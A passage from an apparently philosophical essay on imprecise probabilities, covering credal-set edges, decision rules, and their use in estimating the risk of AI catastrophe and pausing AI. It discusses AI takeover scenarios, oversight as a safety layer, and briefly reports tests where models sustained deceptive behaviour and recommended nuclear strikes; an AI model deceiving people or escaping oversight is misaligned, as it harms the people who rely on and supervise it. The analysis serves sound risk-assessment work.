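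The critics also want to know where the numbers in a range come from. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, give one answer: a person's credal set contains all and only the probability functions that agree with the comparisons the person makes. Suppose Ann thinks a claim about toothpaste is less likely than any event with a chance above 0.8, but has no view about how it compares with events whose chances are slightly below 0.8. Then 0.8 is the upper edge of her range.

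Ann's edge comes from the point where her opinions stop, but a critic will ask why they should stop there. If she thought about the bag for an hour, her range might shrink to between 0.2 and 0.7, and after a week to between 0.3 and 0.6. The edge might then show only how long she has thought about it. DiGiovanni says that an indeterminate belief isn't a guess about what one would conclude after more thought, since a person can expect to remain undecided. That is a real difference, but it is hard to see how Ann could tell whether she would remain undecided or just hasn't thought for long enough.

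The critics' most basic complaint is that nobody has given an argument for imprecision. A precise credence may feel arbitrary, but that isn't a reason to give it up, especially if every alternative is arbitrary too. DiGiovanni would reply that someone with a single number has picked it over its neighbours for no reason. His reply assumes that we shouldn't narrow down our beliefs arbitrarily. In *Permissive epistemology doesn’t imply precise credences / completeness / non-cluelessness*, he says that his arguments depend heavily on this premise and that he hopes to write more about it eventually. The critics have a point, since someone who thinks rationality requires only coherent credences can reject the premise.

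DiGiovanni's smaller point against such people is that nothing makes precise credences the default. Someone might consider all the evidence, notice that a number comes to mind, and still find that they have no view. This makes imprecise credences permissible but not required, as Carr noted about a similar reason.

### The Strange Spinner

All the ranges so far have at least slightly arbitrary edges. In *Does non-measurability favour imprecision?*, Dorr (2023) discusses a case, taken from Yoaav Isaacs, Alan Hájek and John Hawthorne, in which the edges look perfectly principled. God shows you a disc with a freely spinning pointer. God has coloured every point on the rim white or black and then painted over the whole disc. A lamp lights up if the pointer stops at a white point. Each spin is fair, so the chance that the pointer stops in a given arc is proportional to the arc's length.

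However, the white points are scattered so irregularly that they form a non-measurable set, which has no total length. Any measurable set made up only of white points has length zero, and so does any made up only of black points. The fairness of the spin therefore sets only a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 on the chance of light. Every precise credence that the lamp will light up seems arbitrary, but the interval from 0 to 1 matches these bounds exactly. Isaacs, Hájek and Hawthorne conclude that it is rational to have that interval as one's credence.

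Dorr thinks it isn't, and his argument adds a second, ordinary spinner. It looks just like the first, but its white points form a single arc that covers a third of the rim. God tosses a fair coin to decide which spinner to give you. You spin it 30 times, and the lamp lights up 10 times. It seems obvious that you should now be more confident that you have the ordinary spinner.

The ordinary spinner gives your exact sequence of results a probability of

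(1/3)¹⁰ × (2/3)²⁰ = 2²⁰/3³⁰,

or about 5 in a billion. If your credence for the strange spinner runs from 0 to 1 on every spin, some of your functions say that it was certain to produce this sequence and others say that it couldn't. The first group now gives the ordinary spinner a probability of about 5 in a billion, and the second group gives it a probability of 1. So your credence has spread from exactly 1/2 to almost the whole scale. Something similar happens whatever you observe, and your lower edge never gets above 1/2.

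Dorr argues that this would be disastrous for science. A physicist studying how neutrons decay should leave open the hypothesis that their chances of decaying are like those of the strange spinner. But if the physicist gives this hypothesis any credence and treats it the way Isaacs, Hájek and Hawthorne allow, no number of observations will make them more confident of any ordinary hypothesis.

A narrower range doesn't solve the problem. If your credence in light on each spin of the strange spinner runs from 0.2 to 0.6, some function gives every flash a probability of 0.6 and every failure a probability of 0.8. Both are higher than the ordinary spinner's, so after your 30 spins this function gives the ordinary spinner a probability of only about 0.00007. We could require each function to use the same probability on every spin, but a function that always uses 1/3 would still give the ordinary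 spinner a probability of 1/2, so you still wouldn't become more confident. A range that left out 1/3 would have the same problem with some other ordinary spinner. As Dorr says, any upper edge between 0 and 1 would also look arbitrary.

Someone with a precise credence does better here. If you treat the strange spinner like a fair coin, your sequence has a probability of 1 in 2³⁰ on that spinner, and your credence that you have the ordinary one rises to about 0.85. You had no good reason to choose 0.5 over 0.4, but you can learn which spinner you have. So the comparative defence can't consider only how arbitrary a credence is, because the least arbitrary attitude in this case prevents you from learning.

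Joyce suggested that people with very imprecise credences may act as if their credal set were narrower than it is. That might let you bet on the ordinary spinner after your 30 spins. Dorr objects that you would have to be *required* to act as if you had become more confident, and he sees no reason why narrowing the set that way would be compulsory. He also points out that scientists want to find out what the world is like, which takes more than acting as if they had found out.

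Dorr thinks that demanding a principled basis for every feature of a person's credences leads too easily to scepticism, so he doesn't conclude that we need a better source of principled edges. Believers in imprecision also have everyday credences whose edges they can't derive from first principles, and those credences seem reasonable. This helps DiGiovanni against anyone who rejects ranges because their edges are partly arbitrary, but it helps people who prefer a single, partly arbitrary number just as much.

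### Changing credences without new evidence

If some arbitrariness is acceptable, may a person move from one arbitrary attitude to another? Builes and colleagues imagine Delia, whose evidence supports a credence of 0.1 that there is intelligent life on other planets. She thinks it would be fun to believe in it, so she widens her credence to the interval from 0 to 1 and then narrows it to 0.9, without learning anything new. On one natural way of measuring the accuracy of credal sets, neither step seems to make her credence worse. But it is absurd that she can get from 0.1 to 0.9 just by passing through the interval.

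Builes and colleagues prefer Horowitz's approach, on which we judge credences by the guesses they allow when a person is forced to choose. Suppose your credence in rain is 0.4, and you have to guess either that it will rain or that a fair coin will land heads. You should guess heads. If you widened your credence to the interval from 0.3 to 0.7, you could guess either one. From your present point of view, the only difference widening could make is a worse guess. So they conclude that, without new evidence, it is irrational to move from a precise credence to an imprecise one that includes it.

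Narrowing an interval is different. Someone who has the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 can already guess either rain or heads. If they narrow it to 0.4, they lose one of those guesses, but they didn't think it was better than the other. They don't expect to answer any question less well, so narrowing is permissible as far as accuracy goes. This stops Delia at her first step, although someone who already had the interval from 0 to 1 could move to 0.9 if they cared only about accuracy. The paper admits that many people will find that unintuitive.

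This is awkward for DiGiovanni in two ways. First, he thinks we shouldn't narrow our beliefs without a reason, but if Builes and colleagues are right, doing so isn't a mistake as far as accuracy is concerned. He has to object that lacking a reason is bad in itself. Second, if he persuades someone that their precise credence about toothpaste was arbitrary all along, they would presumably want to widen it, which Builes and colleagues forbid without new evidence. Perhaps discovering that you had no reason for a number counts as new evidence about your own reasoning.

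The argument doesn't show whether someone may move an edge from 0.8 to 0.81. Builes and colleagues leave aside changes from one imprecise credence to another, because it is unclear how a person should compare two states that each allow several guesses.

### Two rules for choosing

Someone with a precise credence can choose the option with the highest expected value. A credal set gives each option several expected values, one for each function, so we need another rule. Two common ones are:

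- **Maximality** forbids an option only if some one alternative has higher expected value on every function in the set.
- **E-admissibility** permits an option only if it has the highest expected value, or ties for it, on at least one function in the set.

DiGiovanni starts from maximality. Builes and colleagues favour a rule that forbids an act only if every credence function forbids it, which amounts to E-admissibility. On either rule, narrowing a credence to a single number never permits an act that wasn't already permitted. Narrowing can permit new acts on more cautious rules, such as one that ranks options by their lowest expected value.

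Two bets that Elga uses show how maximality and E-admissibility differ. Let *H* be a proposition on which the evidence is unspecific, and suppose someone's credence in it runs from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A loses $10 if *H* is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if *H* is true and loses $10 otherwise. On a function that gives *H* probability *p*, the expected values in dollars are

A: 15(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 15 − 25*p*

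B: 15*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 25*p* − 10.

So A has positive expected value when *p* is below 0.6, and B has positive expected value when *p* is above 0.4.

Suppose first that the person may take at most one of the bets. Whatever *p* is, at least one of them is worth $2.50 or more, so refusing both is not the best option on any function, and E-admissibility forbids it. But maximality permits refusing both, because neither bet beats refusing on every function. A is worse than refusing on the functions above 0.6, and B is worse on those below 0.4.

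### Elga's objection

Elga offers the person bet A and then, immediately afterwards, bet B. The person knows in advance that both bets will be offered and cares only about money. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, because one bet wins $15 and the other loses $10.

Considered alone, A and B are each better than refusing on some functions and worse on others, so both rules let the person refuse each one. The person may therefore refuse both and give up a sure $5. Nobody with a precise credence would do this, because refusing A makes sense only if *p* is at least 0.6, and refusing B only if *p* is at most 0.4. Elga concludes that rational people don't have imprecise credences.

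The bets also show how much a wide range can cost. Taking A is like selling, for $15, a ticket that pays $25 if *H* is true, and taking B is like buying the same ticket for $10. With a credence from 0.1 to 0.8, the person may refuse to sell for anything under $20 and refuse to buy for anything over $2.50. They could pass up a sure gain of almost $17.50, which is the width of the interval multiplied by $25. Moving the upper edge to 0.80001 would add only a fortieth of a cent, so Elga's objection hardly depends on the exact position of the edges.

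DiGiovanni discusses similar arguments and gives three replies. The first is that the person never strictly prefers the choices that lead to the loss. Neither rule tells them to refuse A or B, and they are free to take the $5. This is true, but Elga's complaint was that a rational person wouldn't even be permitted to refuse both.

The second reply is that people should take their earlier choices into account. DiGiovanni cites a principle of "wise choice" from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. Under this principle, someone who has refused A should take B, because they can see that also refusing B would leave them with nothing instead of a sure $5. If we compare whole plans, maximality forbids refusing both bets, because taking both is better by $5 on every function. The drawback is that two people could have the same credence in *H* and face the same bet B, but only one of them would have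 to take it, because that person refused another bet a minute earlier.

The third reply, which DiGiovanni calls more controversial, is that rationality applies only to a person at a single time. Hedden defends this view under the name "time-slice rationality". If two strangers each refuse one of the bets, together they miss a sure $5, but neither has been irrational. On Hedden's view, the same is true of one person who refuses the two bets at different times.

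The second and third replies conflict over whether the earlier refusal matters. The second, on which it does, is the better answer to this case. The person knows that both bets are coming and remembers what they did about the first, so it is strange to treat the person like two strangers. It also doesn't seem very odd that an earlier choice can make a difference when the person had no view about *H* to guide them. But they have to keep track of what they have refused, which could be difficult over a lifetime of choices.

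### When the exact edge matters

Suppose the person is offered only bet A, which they can take or refuse. The table shows what happens if we move the upper edge of their credence in *H* and leave the lower edge at 0.1.

| Upper edge | Lowest expected value of A | May they refuse A? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80001 | −$5.00025 | Yes |
| 0.8 | −$5 | Yes |
| 0.61 | −$0.25 | Yes |
| 0.59 | $0.25 | No |

The exact edge matters only when it is near a threshold that depends on the payoffs, which is 0.6 for this bet. Moving the edge from 0.8 to 0.80001 doesn't affect the choice, but moving it from 0.61 to 0.59 makes A better than refusing on every function in the set, so the person has to take A. Someone unsure whether their credence stops at 0.75 or 0.85 can ignore the question here, though it would matter for a bet with a threshold of 0.8.

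We can also keep the edge at 0.8 and make the bet more attractive. If A wins $16 instead of $15, the threshold rises only to about 0.62, and the person may still refuse. As with the coin whose chance of heads rose to 51%, a small change doesn't determine the choice, and DiGiovanni treats this as a mark of imprecise belief. Once the prize is over $40, A is better than refusing on every function, and the person must take it. In a note on a similar case, DiGiovanni says a cutoff like this will be vague for human beings and no more arbitrary than the point at which a precise credence rises above 0.5.

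But the two cutoffs have different effects. Someone with a precise credence of 0.8 is almost indifferent to A when the prize is close to $40, so it hardly matters which side of the cutoff the prize falls on. Someone with the interval from 0.1 to 0.8 also has credence functions on which A is worth about $35. If the prize is slightly under $40, they are permitted to turn down a bet that is excellent according to most of their credal set, and if it is slightly over, they are not. So near a threshold, the position of an edge needs more explanation than the position of a single number would. A vague edge makes the change gradual, but whether it happens around $40 or around $25 still depends on the edge's approximate position.

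Small differences also matter more when the probabilities are low. Suppose a $1 precaution would prevent a $5,000 loss. It is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 0.0002. If someone's credence in the loss runs from 0 to 0.0001, maximality forbids the precaution, but if it runs from 0 to 0.0003, maximality permits it. DiGiovanni makes a similar point about rare events in the far future, where errors in the third decimal place or beyond can easily be larger than the probabilities people are trying to compare.

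Differences in where the edges fall also compound when a decision depends on several credences. Suppose a plan costs $40 and returns $100 only if five things go right. If the person's credence in each runs from 0.6 to 0.8, and they treat the five as independent, their credence that the plan will work runs from about 0.08 to 0.33. The plan is worth the money only if its probability of working is at least 0.4, so maximality forbids it. If each upper edge were 0.85 instead, the upper edge for the plan would be about 0.44, and maximality would permit it.

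## Imprecise probabilities for the risk of an AI catastrophe

People who worry about advanced AI often ask each other for their P(doom), the probability that AI will destroy humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. No such catastrophe has ever happened, so there are no frequencies to base an estimate on, and the answers differ widely. A range seems more honest than a single number. But governments may act on these ranges, so it matters who sets their endpoints.

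### The spread of expert opinion

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses by well-known AI researchers that run from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned figures of about 10% to 25%.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts from a 2024 study by Josh Rosenberg and colleagues. In that study, a sceptical group put the probability of AI-induced extinction by 2100 at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25, which is 250 times as high.

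In February 2026, 59 people who were due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, gave their probabilities of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, and the spread partly reflects different interpretations of what it meant. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

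A survey like this is a poor source for the edges of a credence. If the respondents are peers, Elkin and Wheeler's Reasonable Range Principle would keep the credence between 5% and 95%. But those edges are the answers of two people, who took part because the organisers invited them. If LeCun had answered too, the lower edge would presumably have been close to 0. Using the middle half of the answers makes the edges less sensitive to any one person, but nothing about AI makes the middle half a better choice than the middle 80%. The gap between the two groups in Rosenberg's study is even less suitable, because the researchers brought them together to study their disagreement.

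It is also doubtful that the experts are peers. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, a 2025 survey by Field found that experts disagree partly because some know the main safety arguments much better than others. Field also found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. We could count only the experts who know the arguments well, but then we'd have to decide how well they must know them. We might also exclude experts who looked at the arguments early on, found them weak and stopped reading.

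Even if everyone at the summit were a peer with a permissible precise credence, it wouldn't follow that anyone should have the imprecise credence from 14% to 50%. Surveys are good evidence that the question is hard, and perhaps that a very narrow range would be overconfident, but they don't justify ending a range at 50% rather than 60%.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn thinks some of the disagreement comes from asking for a probability at all. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the probability of rolling a star is 1/3, because a third of the faces you have seen have one. But your evidence entitles you to a confidence of only 1/6 that a star will come up, because you know of only one star among the six faces. Lohn calls this second number the Belief in a star.

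The Plausibility of a star is how far a star remains possible. Here it is 4/6, because only two faces rule a star out. Plausibility always equals 1 minus the Belief in the opposite outcome, in this case 1 − 2/6. The gap of 3/6 between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three hidden faces. If you had seen them all, Belief, Plausibility and probability would be equal.

The edges at 1/6 and 4/6 are as principled as those in Ellsberg's urn. The chance of a star is 1/6 if none of the three hidden faces has one, and 4/6 if all of them do. Anyone who has seen the same faces can work out both edges by counting.

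With AI there is nothing to count, so Lohn proposes asking experts for the strength of the evidence on each side. An expert's state is a triplet [*C*, *N*, *I*], where *C* is certainty that there will be a catastrophe, *N* is certainty that there won't, and *I* is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief in a catastrophe is *C*, and its Plausibility is *C* + *I*. The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

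To get a probability from a triplet, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and uses

*p* = *C*/(*C* + *N*).

The concerned group's 0.25 therefore fits very different states of mind. An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] has all the information they need, so their Belief and Plausibility are both 0.25. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] also has a probability of 0.001/0.004 = 0.25, but has almost no evidence either way, so their Belief is 0.001 and their Plausibility is 0.997. A policymaker would want to know which of these an expert meant.

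The two groups could even have the same Belief. If the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], their probabilities would be 0.001 and 0.25, and they would disagree only about the case against a catastrophe and how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't claim this happened, since nobody asked the groups for their triplets. The concerned group thought it significant that more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. This suggests that their Beliefs differed too.

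However, the formula for *p* strangely assigns a probability of 1 to someone with very weak evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, such as [0.001, 0, 0.999]. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes gives about 0.5 instead. But it also gives about 0.5 for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], so 0.25 no longer fits both of Lohn's triplets. His warning that one number can hide different amounts of ignorance still holds, but how much it hides depends on the formula.

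### Combining two experts

Lohn also shows how to combine the opinions of several experts. Suppose expert A is 15% confident that there will be a catastrophe and expert B is 20% confident, and both are certain about the remainder. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. We multiply to find how far they agree and how far they conflict:

- Both say catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Both say no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
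- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a combined triplet of [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Dempster's rule instead discards the conflict and divides 0.03 and 0.68 by their sum, 0.71. This gives [0.042, 0.958, 0], so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.042.

The result changes again if the experts' remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, or if an analyst trusts each expert only 30%. In the second case, the analyst multiplies each expert's certainties by 0.3 and counts the rest as ignorance, so A's triplet becomes [0.045, 0.255, 0.7].

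| What the remainder means | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Ignorance | Either rule | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty, with 30% trust | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty, with 30% trust | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Certainty, with 30% trust | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

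The same two opinions give an upper figure anywhere from 0.042 to 1, depending on how they are combined. There are sometimes good reasons for choosing one method. Dempster's and Yager's rules are for experts with independent evidence, while logarithmic pooling, which works roughly like an average, suits experts who have read the same material, and most AI experts have probably read much of it in common. But it is hard to see what would justify trusting them 30% rather than 50%. Using 30% would lower the last Plausibility in the table from 0.75 to about 0.59.

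Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility aren't always lower and upper bounds on a probability. They are for the half-seen die, but they may not be when conflicting experts are combined. For example, Dempster's rule gave 0.042 when neither expert had said less than 0.15. The rule treats each expert as bringing separate evidence against a catastrophe, so the combined figure is lower than either of theirs. Keeping both experts' probability functions in a credal set, as Elkin and Wheeler recommend, would give edges at 0.15 and 0.2.

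The experts set these edges when they judge the strength of the evidence, and the analyst sets them again by choosing a level of trust and a rule. Lohn accepts that having several rules with different results is an important shortcoming, and that policymakers should be as sceptical of these judgments as they are of probabilities. He defends the method mainly as a better way to think and talk about risk. He recommends that analysts keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and that it won't. That seems worth doing even if nobody can justify the exact numbers.

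### Four layers of safety

Another approach splits the question into parts that may be easier to judge. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
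- **Oversight.** Humans can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They treat these as layers of safety, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Doom happens only if every layer fails, so its probability is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, P(doom) is 0.5⁴ = 6.25%. (They consider the next few thousand years and count near-extinction and loss of autonomy as doom, so we can't compare their figures directly with surveys about extinction by 2100.)

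Ranges compound here, as they did for the plan that needed five things to go right. Suppose four safeguards are independent and each fails with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. The probability that all four fail is then between 0.3⁴ = 0.0081 and 0.7⁴ = 0.2401. The upper edge is a little over twice the lower edge for each safeguard, but about 30 times the lower edge for all four together. Moving each safeguard's lower edge from 0.3 to 0.25 would roughly halve the lower edge of the result, to about 0.004.

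The final range also depends on which combinations of values the credal set allows. The range from 0.0081 to 0.2401 assumes that one member of the set is optimistic about every safeguard and another is pessimistic about every one. Suppose instead that each member's four failure probabilities average 0.5, so that a member who is pessimistic about one safeguard is more optimistic about others. Each safeguard's failure probability can still be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, but the probability that all four fail now runs only from 0.7² × 0.3² = 0.0441 to 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. There is no obvious reason to adopt this restriction, but it shows that explaining the edges of each safeguard's interval wouldn't be enough to explain the edges of the final range.

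Cappelen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a hesitant pessimist thinks each layer has a 5% to 25% chance of working. In their preprint, they put this person's P(doom) between roughly 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 0.75⁴, or about 32%. They treat the large spread in such results as a negative finding, because reasonable disagreements about each layer lead to huge disagreements about doom.

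The person who estimates the layers sets all of these edges. Cappelen and colleagues give reasons for doubting each layer. For example, a ban is hard to achieve when companies and countries are racing each other. Such reasons justify lowering the estimated chance that a ban will work, but they don't determine whether to stop at 0.3 or 0.2.

The better argument doesn't need exact edges. Suppose someone thinks there is at most an 80% chance that humanity survives because AI progress plateaus. To keep P(doom) under 5%, they must then give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance of working if there is no plateau. Readers can judge whether they are that confident without first deciding where their range of credences ends.

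### Layers that depend on each other, and layers nobody has thought of

In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on this model, Grossi (2025) argues that 6.25% is too low even for someone who is indifferent about every layer. One of the best ways to oversee powerful AI may be to use aligned AI, and that kind of oversight fails if alignment has failed. Grossi supposes that half the chance of successful oversight depends on aligned AI. Oversight then has only a 25% chance of working once alignment has failed, so P(doom) rises to 0.5³ × 0.75 = 9.375%. If he instead divides oversight into three kinds, only one of which could still work after alignment fails, P(doom) rises to about 10.4%.

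Grossi is right that we should take this dependence into account, but his figures are less convincing. He assumes that aligned AI would guarantee successful oversight. Since alignment has a 50% chance of success, oversight through aligned AI should have at least a 50% chance too. His calculation gives it only 25%. The result also depends on how many kinds of oversight he lists. With ten kinds, only one of which could still work, the same method would give about 11.9%. Indifference led to the same problem when it made the probability of a black marble depend on how many colours we listed.

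Grossi's other objection is that the four layers may not cover every way to survive. We could add a catch-all layer for the unknown ways, but nobody knows how many there are. If the catch-all has a 50% chance of working, P(doom) falls from 6.25% to 3.125%. If it instead contains four separate ways to survive, each with a 50% chance, P(doom) falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a number or a range, and that the same is probably true of P(doom).

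This goes too far, because an extra way to survive can't make doom more likely. The catch-all's chance of failing is at most 1, so someone who accepts the four figures of 50% should have a P(doom) of at most 6.25%. Only the lower edge has lost its support. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept a similar point from Leonard Dung and agree that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that this bound is far too high. By analogy, someone who has listed the usual reasons for missing a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, will rarely find that a friend stayed away for a reason not on the list.

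But people miss parties often enough that we know why, whereas nobody has watched a civilization survive the arrival of extremely powerful AI. The comparison therefore gives little support for any particular lower edge of the range, although the upper edge is still useful to someone deciding whether the risk is small enough to ignore.

### Averaging the range away

Someone unsure about a safeguard could also assign probabilities to its possible failure rates and take the average. Suppose each of the four safeguards is equally likely to have a failure probability of 0.3 or 0.7, independently of the others. The average for each is 0.5, so the probability that all four fail is 0.5⁴ = 6.25%. This person has a precise credence, however unsure they are about the safeguards, whereas the credal set gave a range from 0.81% to 24.01%.

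The average doesn't show how the possible risks are distributed, which could matter. There is an 11 in 16 chance that at least two of the safeguards have the lower failure rate, in which case the risk is 4.41% or less. So the true risk is probably below the average, and a few very dangerous possibilities raise the average.

*Dissolving AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by Bates, centres on this observation. It concerns parameter uncertainty, or uncertainty about the numbers that go into a model. Bates used people's estimates for each step on the way to a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI to calculate a distribution of possible risks. In that distribution, there is a 33.2% chance that the risk is below 1% and a 7.6% chance that it is above 35%. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

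Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, but the ordinary average of the same distribution is 9.65%. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less influence to the high estimates here. That makes some sense for combining different people's forecasts, but not for one person's uncertainty about the true risk. Suppose a fair coin decides whether we draw from an urn with 1% red marbles or one with 50%. Our credence in red should be 25.5%, the ordinary average. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, and anyone who relied on it to sell tickets for 10p that pay £1 if the marble is red would lose over 15p a ticket on average.

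Averaging removes the edges, but someone still has to choose the weights. If we give each failure rate of 0.7 a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the 6.25% becomes about 8.5%. If the four rates are always either all high or all low, it becomes 12.4% even with equal weights. Bates's model took its values from survey answers and weighted each answer equally. This is simple, but it makes the result depend on who answered the survey.

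*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* later argued more broadly for putting explicit probability distributions into models of AI risk. Its example is a long dispute in California in which 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan after using a model to focus their discussion on specific assumptions and options. A model can help people see where they disagree even if they never agree on the numbers. Lohn accepts that distributions improve on single numbers, but objects that they add structure people can rarely justify, such as a uniform or bell-shaped curve. Joyce made the same objection to spreading credence evenly over the possible biases of a coin.

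### Whether governments should use these numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reject all estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe as a basis for policy. Forecasters usually start from the frequency of similar events, and people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether we will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land in the next ten years, nobody would take the estimate seriously without seeing their evidence, and they think estimates of AI risk should meet the same standard.

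They also argue, on political grounds, that a policymaker who restricts people's freedom because of a probability has to be able to explain that probability to the public, and that the forecaster has to supply the explanation. This is a demand for principled edges too, though Narayanan and Kapoor don't put it that way. If a government would act on a risk of 10% but not on one of 5%, and it puts the risk between 6% and 30%, citizens can fairly ask why the range doesn't begin at 4%, and it isn't much of an answer to say that the experts felt it should begin at 6%.

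*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) had already defended the use of such estimates. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers warned against the launch, and they had no large statistical trials to draw on either. When doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with experts' imprecise and contested probabilities. This is a good reply to anyone who would ignore the risk of an AI catastrophe until somebody can measure it, because ignoring it also requires an assumption about its size. But the engineers knew a great deal about how the shuttle worked, and the gap between their evidence and ours about superintelligent AI may be much larger than the paper suggests.

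Since 2024, researchers have collected more evidence about parts of the question. Lohn mentions tests in which AI models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, and simulated crises in which models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons 95% of the time. These are measured frequencies, so there is more data on the subject than the comparison with aliens suggests. But as he points out, experts still don't know when a model would start to deceive people, how society would respond, or how far humans would follow an AI's advice in a real crisis. The measurements could narrow the range for one step in an argument without narrowing the range for P(doom) much.

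Officials may not need a range if they only have to decide whether the risk is above some threshold. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports a survey on AI and national security that included a similar question. Of the respondents, 61% thought the risk of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed the limit they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. They could answer without giving the edges of a range. However, each respondent had their own threshold, so the result doesn't show whether they thought the risk was high or had set a low threshold.

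### Whether pausing AI would help

Someone deciding what to do about the risk also needs to know whether a policy would raise or lower it, and a range of probabilities can leave even that open. DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* gives the example of a pause in AI development. A pause could give safety research time to catch up and governments time to prepare. But it could also come too early, when the most advanced models are still too different from the dangerous ones for research on them to be useful. Computing power could accumulate during the pause, making progress sudden once it ends, and reckless developers might carry on while cautious ones obeyed. Grossi adds that if AI research lost its funding and powerful AI arrived anyway, our methods for controlling it might be out of date.

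DiGiovanni imagines someone who thinks hard about all this and still can't say whether a pause is more likely to lower existential risk or to raise it. They don't find the two equally likely either. If signatures on an open letter for a pause rose from 34,000 to 40,000, that would be slightly more evidence for a pause, but they still wouldn't have a view. DiGiovanni isn't confident that people should be this undecided about a pause, and offers the case only as an illustration.

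Suppose, for illustration, that without a pause, alignment and oversight would each fail with probability 0.5, so the risk is 0.25. A pause would lower the first probability to between 0.4 and 0.45, but might raise the second to as much as 0.65. Multiplying the lower edges of these ranges gives a risk with a pause of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and multiplying the upper edges gives 0.45 × 0.65 = 0.2925. Across the functions in the credal set, the effect of the pause therefore ranges from lowering the risk by 0.05 to raising it by about 0.04.

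If the only aim is to reduce the risk, maximality permits both pausing and not pausing. But if the upper edge for oversight were 0.55 instead of 0.65, the risk with a pause would be at most 0.2475, and maximality would forbid not pausing. At 0.56, the maximum risk with a pause is 0.252, and both options are permitted again. So a difference of 0.01 in one edge can determine whether a government must pause AI development. The person weighing the arguments sets that edge where they no longer feel able to say which consideration is stronger, and the considerations don't determine whether that point is 0.55 or 0.56.

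An obvious objection is that this permits almost anything. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen compares giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, with giving to the Make-a-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Bednets may affect population growth, which affects natural resources, wild animals, technology and perhaps the risk of extinction. On some reasonable ways of weighing these effects, bednets do more good in the long run than granting wishes, and on others they do less, so maximality permits either donation. Some critics conclude that such imprecise beliefs must be a mistake.

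DiGiovanni replies that maximality gives sensible advice about ordinary goals. On every plausible probability function, wandering blindly into the road is more dangerous than walking on the pavement. If the rule gives little guidance to someone who wants to improve the entire future of the universe, the problem may be that the goal is extremely ambitious. He also thinks that changing our beliefs because we dislike what they permit would be motivated reasoning. People can still choose for other reasons, such as a duty to stop atrocities that are happening now, or moral limits on what they may do to others.

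The second part of this reply is reasonable, since a belief isn't false just because it fails to tell us what to do. The first part works better for bednets than for a pause. Someone who only wants their own family to survive the next thirty years also needs to know whether a pause would make that more likely, and DiGiovanni's considerations leave them just as undecided, so an ambitious goal can't be the whole explanation. The road example also depends on leaving out implausible functions, such as one on which drivers are especially careful around people who aren't looking. We have seen enough road accidents to justify leaving that function out, but we have no such record to settle disagreements about which functions are plausible for a pause in AI development.

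## Imprecise forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Timelines raise the same questions about edges as P(doom), but it is easier to see where the numbers come from because some forecasters publish their timelines in great detail and revise them every few months.

### One wide distribution or a set of distributions

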